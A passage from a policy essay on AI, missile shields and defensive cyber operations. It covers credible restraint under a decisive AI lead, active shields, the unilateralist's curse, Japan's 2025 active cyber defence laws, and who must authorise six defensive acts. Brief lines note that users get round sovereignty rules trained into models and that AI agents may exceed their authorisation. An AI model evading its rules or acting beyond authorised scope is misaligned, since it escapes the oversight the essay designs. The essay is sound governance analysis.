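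American officials reply that the shield only protects Americans and that its rivals armed first. When Trump presented the programme in May 2025, Guetlein listed the missiles with several warheads, hypersonic weapons and space weapons that other countries had been building. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Golden Dome for China's build-up, which began years earlier. It is less reassuring about 2035, because Trump's order still covers attacks by major powers and the Pentagon has refused to brief even the Congressional Budget Office on the design. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* mentions a November report in which Congress's research service asks how Russia and China might respond.

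### Promising not to use an overwhelming lead

A perfect shield would be one route to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one state get its way against all others and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the fear that powerful AI would give the United States such a lead. A rival that expected to be "trampled", meaning that its survival as a country would be at stake, might attack before the United States gained that lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

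A decisive lead may never be possible. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and would also have to stop nuclear powers from retaliating. Preventing retaliation would be difficult. If a first strike destroyed 90% of a rival's 500 warheads and a shield had a 99% chance of stopping each of the remaining 50, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, who concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely for technical reasons. But a government may start a war over an advantage that it wrongly believes is coming.

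Two things make promises hard to believe in this setting. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem. A penalty that matters to the United States today might be trivial if AI made the country immensely rich and strong. The other is the type shift problem. The people in charge may change, or the same people may want more once they can have it. Jervis made a similar point about successors in 1978, but a decisive lead raises the stakes because the other side would get no second chance.

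Their model shows which kinds of promise can work. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by trampling its rival. If the penalty for breaking its word is 30, it still gains 70 and breaks its word. The promise holds only if the penalty is at least 100. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't help, because the money is gone whether or not the government tramples its rival. Even after spending 120 on gestures, it would still gain 100 by trampling. Any aggressive government would also be glad to make such gestures while it waited for its lead. A large enough penalty works even if the rival doesn't know whether it is dealing with a peaceful government or an aggressive one that has committed itself to the penalty.

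| Measure | What it does | Why a rival may still worry |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Put the government's reputation at risk | A dominant state may not need a reputation, and its voters may not mind |
| Regular diplomacy | Gives repeated evidence of aims, and shows when the other side is alarmed | Talk costs little |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules AI models are trained to follow | Makes models likelier to refuse to help trample | Users get round such rules, and a government can train another model |
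| Limits built into AI hardware | Keep AI systems from gaining threatening abilities | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research can also lead to weapons |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Show what the present government wants | They may leave or change |
| Wider oversight of secret weapons programmes | Lets more of Congress object | The change may itself hint at new weapons |
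| Consulting Congress before a first strike | Makes a sudden attack politically costlier | Presidents have often used force without approval, and covert action has its own exceptions |
| Escrow, such as keeping AI chips abroad and using them remotely | Lets the host seize or destroy them after a breach | The loss may be too small, or the owner may take the chips back by force |
| Automatic degradation | Locks or destroys important American assets after an American first strike | Someone could forge the trigger, and the owner could build new systems outside the scheme |

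Patell and Guest don't expect any of these measures to be enough alone, and they admit that the last two are far from anything Washington would accept today. They still think the measures are worth trying, because a rival that doubts the danger may need only modest reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive lead, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that it would then trample others. The rival would put the danger of being trampled at 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If a war would certainly stop the American project and would do the rival a tenth as much harm as being trampled, the rival gains by fighting only when the danger is above 10%. At 6% it would stay at peace, and modest reassurance would add some margin. A rival that was certain the United States would get a decisive lead would put the danger at 40%, and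 modest measures would hardly bring that below 10%. A rival might also need reassurance only until it caught up.

### Active shields

Patell and Guest's other speculative measure comes from Drexler, who in 1987 proposed weapons with built-in limits on attacking. The weapons armies need for defence have usually been useful for offence too. A weapon that could sense an attack might stay locked until one was under way, so that its owner could not use it to strike first. Drexler's weapons would restrict the state that owns them, whereas the active shield imagined by Peterson and her colleagues polices everybody. Patell and Guest set three criteria for such weapons.

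Rivals must be confident that a weapon has the lock, that its owner cannot remove it and that nobody is building replacements without one. An owner can change a missile's software after an inspector has checked it. Owners may also refuse to show the software, because anyone who reads it may learn how to defeat the weapon. Nuclear weapons have locks that stop an officer from firing without authorisation, which shows that reliable locks are feasible, but those locks do not restrain the government that holds the codes.

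Locked weapons must also make up a large enough part of the arsenal. A hundred locked drones would reassure nobody if the same army had 400 ordinary missiles. Missile defence has this problem. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles already looks like an active shield, but a rival fears that the other side's offensive missiles would strike first and leave the interceptors only ten missiles to stop instead of a hundred. To reassure the rival, the United States would have to lock its offensive missiles, or design the interceptors to let the rival's reply through if America had struck first. No government seems likely to agree to the second option.

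Finally, neither side should be able to deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened. The owner could feed it false radar data to unlock it for a first strike. An attacker could jam or fool the sensors to keep it locked during a real attack. Today's AI systems are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. Negotiators would also struggle to agree on the trigger, because each government would favour conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

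A simpler lock depends on where the weapon is rather than on whether its country is under attack. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. Such a missile could not retaliate against that adversary either, so this kind of lock suits short-range weapons better. Drones that stopped working 50 kilometres from their own coast could defend an island but would be little use for invading a continent. Even an imperfect lock would help if it left a first strike likely to fail and a defence likely to succeed.

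### Whether alarming others coerces them

Under Nozick's 1969 account, a government that builds a shield without making a proposal to anyone coerces no one. By Wertheimer's moral baseline, a state is no worse off than it ought to be if the only change is that its neighbour has become harder to destroy. The law leads to a similar conclusion. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice said that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The United States had accepted such a rule about missile defence until June 2002, when it withdrew by the agreed procedure.

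If causing alarm were enough to count as coercion, the most nervous government in a region could decide how well all the others may defend themselves. Jervis recounts an argument by the Austrian statesman Metternich that shows where treating alarm as coercion can lead. Metternich held that no state may interfere in another's affairs, but that a state which takes a false step at home disturbs its neighbours and so interferes with them. He concluded that great powers had a duty to supervise small ones.

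A shield can impose on a rival whether or not the rival feels threatened. In the missile example, the rival could once land ten missiles after being attacked and can now land only one, so the shield has reduced its options without its agreement. A neighbour's better lock may also leave the man across the street worse off, but it does not help her break into his house, whereas the shield lets its owner attack the rival and face less retaliation.

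Someone who calls a shield coercive can point to the British navy or to Anderson's test of unequal power. If the owner could disarm the rival whenever it liked, the rival would have to keep that in mind in every dispute. Holding that power without using it is closer to domination in Pettit's sense. The owner coerces the rival in the ordinary sense when it tells the rival to give up some islands or be attacked, a threat the shield makes believable.

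On balance, a shield that only alarms another state affects that state without imposing on it. A shield that takes away another state's ability to answer an attack is an imposition, even if its owner sincerely means it for defence, and it needs a justification. That justification is easier to find if the rival kept its missiles to bully its neighbours than if it kept them to deter invasion, though most arsenals serve both purposes. A shield against a handful of North Korean missiles barely reduces Russia's ability to retaliate, while one built to stop everything China has would greatly reduce China's.

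Act F is mild by comparison as long as the shield covers hospitals, waterworks and the systems a government needs to give orders in a crisis. The government could make it milder by publishing a list of what the shield covers and by keeping the company's staff and models out of government hacking operations. If it instead assigned the same team to break into the neighbour's power grid, the neighbour would have good reason to regard the two projects as one.

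## Which defensive acts need someone else's authorisation

A defender that acts only on its own systems should need no permission, and one that works on a partner's systems should need only the partner's permission. By that rule, the hospital company may patch its servers (act A) and patrol its members' networks (act C) without asking a court or a ministry. Some people would want an outside body to approve even these acts, because an AI that can repair a hospital's network can often break into another network.

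### Purely defensive deployments

Buterin would leave people free to harden their systems because a well-patched server gives its owner no power over anyone. Waiting for permission also gives attackers time. Suppose a ministry had to approve every repair an AI made and took two days each time. A hospital with 50 urgent flaws a year could spend up to 100 days exposed to attacks it already knew how to prevent.

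International law does not require prior approval even for armed self-defence. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that defends itself against an armed attack must immediately report its measures to the Security Council, but it may act first. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice treated the American failure to report as a sign that the United States did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. If a state may use armed force before reporting to the Security Council, it would be odd to require a hospital to get approval before installing a software patch.

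In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) want governments to tell legislatures about autonomous cyber operations, but they also exempt "purely defensive AI tools". The exemption answers the objection that a duty to disclose might deter states from using AI to protect themselves.

John Locke gave an early argument for requiring outside permission in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he wrote that people should not judge their own cases because self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends. A company paid to stop attacks on hospitals will tend to see attacks even where there are none, and its mistakes may harm strangers. Locke still allowed a man to kill a thief who attacks him, because the law cannot act in time to save him. Once the force is over, the victim must turn to the law. By that reasoning, the company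 may block a hostile router immediately, but it needs a judge's permission to enter the router afterwards.

AI companies already apply a version of this argument to their tools. Many defenders need a company's approval to use its least restricted models, even on their own servers. But a company is a poor substitute for a court, because it has a commercial interest in the decision and applicants it rejects may have nowhere to appeal.

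A middle course between these positions is to require defenders to give notice and submit to audit, but not to ask first. The US Congress has adopted a form of this. As Malik and colleagues point out, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees every quarter on all offensive and "significant defensive" military operations in cyberspace, but its officers can act without waiting for the committees. Japan requires companies that run essential infrastructure to register important equipment and report breaches.

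For the hospital company, this could mean telling a regulator which agents it runs and what they can do, and letting an auditor check twice a year whether any agent had accessed a machine that was not on its list. That seems reasonable for a company using an AI that could attack other people's systems, but excessive for a clinic whose antivirus program can only act on the clinic's own machines. Audits happen too late to stop an agent from accessing the wrong machine, so they can't replace limits on which machines it may access.

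### When any one of many people could act

Outside permission becomes more valuable as more people gain the ability to take the same drastic action. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). If several people can each take an action alone, and each judges its value separately, the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it's a good idea. The group will then act too often, even if all its members are careful and mean well.

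Suppose ten security companies discover the same network of hijacked routers. Each knows a command that would delete the malware, but none knows that it would also wreck a common model of router. Each company has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the command justified, and their mistakes are independent.

- The chance that one company holds back is 95%.
- The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
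- The chance that at least one sends the command is therefore about 40%.

Even if ten companies each independently judge correctly 19 times out of 20, the routers' owners face a two-in-five chance of losing their equipment. With 50 companies, the chance is about 92%. The company that acts will also tend to be the one that made the worst mistake, as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value the most. AI worsens the problem by giving more people the skill to act.

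Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The companies could share their evidence and decide together. Each could ask why nine others have not acted, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. Or they could agree on a rule, such as following the majority. If one company could act only when a second agreed, the chance of disaster in the example would fall from 40% to about 9%. If one commission judged every proposal to send the command, and had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of disaster would be 2% (40% × 5%).

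Adding bodies with a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the command is harmless and would protect thousands of people, but ten agencies must all approve it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. At least one will then refuse about 40% of the time. One competent reviewer with separate sources of information is better than ten agencies that can each refuse.

The curse does not apply to act A. If ten hospitals each decide whether to install a patch and one decides badly, only that hospital's servers go down. The curse also does not apply when only one company can act, since the chance of a mistake stays at 5%. It matters much less if others can quickly undo the act, as when a hospital blocks the wrong address for an hour.

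It also disappears if everyone makes the same mistake. When all ten companies rely on one false intelligence report, either all are fooled or none are, so the chance of a wrongful act stays at 5%. Consulting each other would then not help, and neither would a commission that read the same report.

When several people can each act alone, it is more likely that at least one will, which can be good if the act helps others. If ten researchers find a flaw in hospital software and each has an even chance of reporting it privately to the maintainers, at least one almost certainly will. But if each is deciding whether to publish the flaw before a patch exists, one hasty researcher is enough to expose every hospital that uses the software.

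### Who could give permission

Six kinds of people or bodies might authorise a defensive act. The authorisation speeds below are rough because they depend on the country and on whether anyone is on duty at night.

| Who authorises | Speed | Independence from the defender | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's owner | Minutes, or never if nobody can find him | High, unless he depends on the defender | The defender, under its agreement with the owner |
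| A court | Hours or days | High, though the judge may hear only one side | Mainly the officials who supplied the evidence |
| A minister | Minutes to days | Low when the government is the defender | The minister, to parliament and voters |
| An independent commission | Hours or days | Depends on who appoints its members and can dismiss them | The commission, usually to parliament |
| A legislature | Days to receive a notice, months to pass a law | Higher if opposition members take part | Its members, to voters |
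| An international body | Days, or never if its members disagree | Mixed, since members may judge their allies or themselves | Almost nobody |

The owner is the best person to ask because the property is theirs, but owners of hijacked routers are hard to find and may ignore a message from a stranger. An owner's consent also counts for less when other people will bear the damage. A court is good at judging a single case on evidence, which is why American police obtain warrants before cleaning infected computers. A minister can be reached at any hour, but may belong to the government that wants to act.

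Legislatures are too slow to approve individual operations and are better at setting the rules for them. Malik and colleagues also want legislatures to be told about individual operations. Their October 2026 proposal would require a government to notify a committee entitled to see secret material within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive cyber operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would state the scope of the targets and the damage the government could foresee, and confirm that officials had weighed that damage against the purpose. Committee members could question the technical staff in private, because it is easier to write a false summary than to give consistent false answers.

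Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They concluded that at most one, the pair of American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only about intelligence operations. The laws that give the British, French and Australian committees access to secrets largely keep them away from current operations. Malik and colleagues prefer the Canadian arrangement, in which a minister may postpone the review of a current operation but must give reasons and let the review go ahead when the operation ends.

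The paper's reading of the statutes is its most useful part. The historical cases are weaker support for a rule about AI, because two of them, Stuxnet and the NotPetya attack of 2017, were ordinary malware. A government could also escape the duty by calling an operation defensive. The American Joint Chiefs classify missions by purpose, so a military team that entered a stranger's router to stop an attack would be on a defensive mission. The exemption for defensive operations would be safer if it covered only AI that stays within the systems of the defender and its consenting partners.

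A companion paper, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), asks for more than notice. Governments would need a legislature's authorisation, and not merely an executive order, before deploying an autonomous cyber weapon whose possible targets include civilian ones. Nayak and colleagues also score how well people control such a system, from 0 to 1. The score combines how well they understand the system, predict it, stop it, have time to intervene, and check its actions afterwards. The lowest acceptable score is

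0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the target most likely to be civilian is civilian, and R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which the paper sets at 15. For a router that is certainly civilian, the formula gives a threshold of 0.98. The paper's imaginary well-governed system scores only 0.91, so it fails. The paper chose its own weights, so the scores are weak evidence about real agents. But its five questions would be sensible for any body deciding whether to let an AI act outside its owner's network.

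### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has combined several of these forms of approval in one system. Two laws passed in May 2025 let the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, enter computers that attackers are using and neutralise them. This covers steps such as deleting malicious programs or changing settings to lock the attacker out, but not destroying the server, according to @IT's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026). Most of these computers will be abroad, since 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, according to the government's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025).

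A police operation against a foreign server goes through roughly these steps:

1. **The threat.** The police identify traffic that attackers are using or seem to be using. They must have reason to fear serious harm to someone's life, body or property if they do nothing, and the need must be urgent.
2. **The plan.** Where national security is at stake, the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, deliberates on how to respond. Its guidelines, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), give as the typical case a campaign in which the same attacker repeatedly targets the government or a vital industry.
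3. **The other country.** The police consult the foreign minister before acting on a computer abroad, as Mynavi News' *能動的サイバー防御とは* (2026) explains.
4. **Independent approval.** A commission set up to oversee the system gives the final permission. Its head is Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.
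5. **The act.** A specially designated officer may order the computer's administrator to take the necessary steps or take them himself, under the amendment that the Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the companion bill describes.

The military joins the police in grave cases, such as sophisticated attacks with a foreign government behind them, but needs the prime minister's order to do so. In an emergency, the authorities may act without the commission's approval and notify it afterwards.

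Ordering the administrator to act could matter a good deal to somebody like the stranger in act D, because he could remove the malware himself and nobody would have to enter his router. But the order would bind him only if he lived in Japan, and officers need not wait for him if the danger is too close.

The two laws take effect in stages. The Straits Times reported that the powers to neutralise servers came into force on 1 October 2026 for the police and the military, but @IT reported that the police powers would follow by November. Further powers to collect communications data without consent start on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

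Within weeks, a company asked the government to act. GMO Internet rents out remote desktops that many customers use for automated currency trading. On 24 October it announced that it had asked the government to neutralise the servers of criminals who had broken into its service. The break-in may have affected up to 26,739 of GMO's servers. GMO's head, Masatoshi Kumagai, accepted that the firm was not one of the designated infrastructure companies and that the decision was the government's. The developer who blogs as Jxck (2026), in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, objects that a victim cannot order such an operation, any more than a burgled householder can tell the police whose home to search.

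This usefully separates private interests from public force, because a company that could demand an operation would be judging its own case. The government would not say whether it had acted for GMO. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said an answer could tell the attackers how it was responding, according to Mynavi News' *企業への不正アクセスが急増* (2026). Silence is reasonable during an operation, but if it lasts for years, people whose computers the police have entered by mistake may never learn whom to complain to.

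Japan Press Weekly, an outlet close to the Japanese Communist Party, objects that police need no court warrant. Jxck compares the power to the one police already have to enter a house without permission when they hear screams inside. The comparison works for a single attack in progress, but it is less convincing for a campaign that the National Security Council has had weeks to discuss, because there would have been time to seek a warrant.

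The commission is meant to fill that gap, though the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* found its independence and effectiveness unclear. How often the authorities ask it first will show its role better than its legal status does. If they asked first in 95 cases out of 100, it would be authorising operations, but if they used the emergency exception in 95, it would be auditing them afterwards. Faster attacks by AI will push the authorities towards the exception, so the commission should publish each year how often they use each route, which it could do without naming targets.

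Approval in Tokyo also does not bind anyone abroad. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a study for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, accepts that states with a broad view of sovereignty might regard these operations as violations. Japan could defend them as countermeasures (otherwise unlawful responses to another state's unlawful act) or plead necessity in the face of grave danger. Yamaguchi recommends testing each measure beforehand to keep its effects within intended limits, and releasing some information afterwards so other countries can judge whether it was justified.

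Japan's new powers to collect communications cover only traffic that crosses its borders or passes through the country, because parliament left out purely domestic traffic. On 10 November 2026 the minister for cyber security, Toshiharu Furukawa, said that the government was about to start studying whether to include it, according to 日本時事新聞's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」 古川サイバー担当相* (2026). If the government wants that power, it should have to ask parliament again, because the members who voted in 2025 agreed to something narrower.

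### Force against a danger that has not arrived

Nobody in Japan's system could authorise act E, because the company fears only what the AI in the data centre might do later. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane considered such cases in "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), written after the invasion of Iraq. They proposed holding states accountable both before and after they use preventive force, rather than forbidding it entirely, because waiting can lead to many deaths.

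Before using force, a state would have to present its evidence and aims to the UN Security Council and agree to a later review. Afterwards, an impartial body would go to the country where force was used and check whether the danger had been real and whether the state had done what it said it would. If the review found the force unjustified, the state would bear costs, such as compensating its victims. If it found the force justified, the states that had opposed it would have to share the expense. Both sides would therefore have a reason to be honest, even governments that might otherwise refuse out of habit or rivalry.

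Because a permanent member can veto Security Council resolutions, Buchanan and Keohane also considered letting a coalition of democracies decide instead when the Council failed to act. Other countries could fairly object that the coalition would choose its own members and might often be judging its friends. The strongest states could also refuse to pay penalties, so these would fall mainly on weaker ones.

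The later review would be harder for AI than for the weapons that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind. Inspectors in Iraq could search for chemical shells and find none. If a government burned down a data centre, inspectors would have little left to examine, and even examining an intact AI might not show what it would have done a year later. A state that wanted its judgement checked would have to keep a copy of the AI and its training records under guard for the reviewers, which might itself be dangerous. Without that evidence, the state could hardly expect others to believe that the danger had been real.

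The hospital company couldn't use the scheme, which is for states.

### What each of the six acts needs

An authorisation covers a particular act, but AI agents can go beyond it without anyone deciding that they should. Whoever gives permission therefore needs to specify in advance what would show that the agents have done so. These signs should be facts an auditor can find in a log or a contract, because a defender who has gone too far will usually still believe it is defending.

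In act F, the government needs its legislature's approval because the shield will monitor the country's networks. It doesn't need other states' permission unless a treaty requires it, but if the shield would remove a rival's ability to retaliate, the government would be wise to negotiate a treaty before building the shield.

| Act | Who must agree | When | What would show that the act has outgrown its authorisation |
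|---|---|---|---|
| A: patches its own servers | Nobody outside the company | No approval needed; the company keeps logs for audit | The agent changes a machine that the company does not own |
| B: finds flaws in open-source software | Nobody, to study its own copy; it should agree the pace of reports with the maintainers | Before it sends reports in bulk or publishes a flaw | It tests flaws on other people's live systems, or stores them for later use |
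| C: patrols member hospitals | Each hospital, and the owners of any leased machines | Before the patrol begins, and again when the AI gains new powers | The agent reads files or enters machines outside the agreed list, or a hospital can no longer leave |
| D: cleans a stranger's router | The owner, or a court or public body with authority over the router | Before entry; in an emergency, public officers may act first if the law allows it and requires immediate notice | The agent deletes more than the named malware, keeps a way back in, or moves to another machine |
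| E: disables a foreign data centre | The state where it stands, or the Security Council; the company's own government cannot authorise it alone | Before any force, with an independent review afterwards | The operation spreads to other projects or to the city's power supply, or continues after inspectors find no danger |
| F: becomes a national shield | The country's legislature; other states only where a treaty requires it | Before it starts, and at fixed intervals afterwards | It enters foreign computers, collects domestic traffic that the law left out, or shares staff and models with hacking teams |
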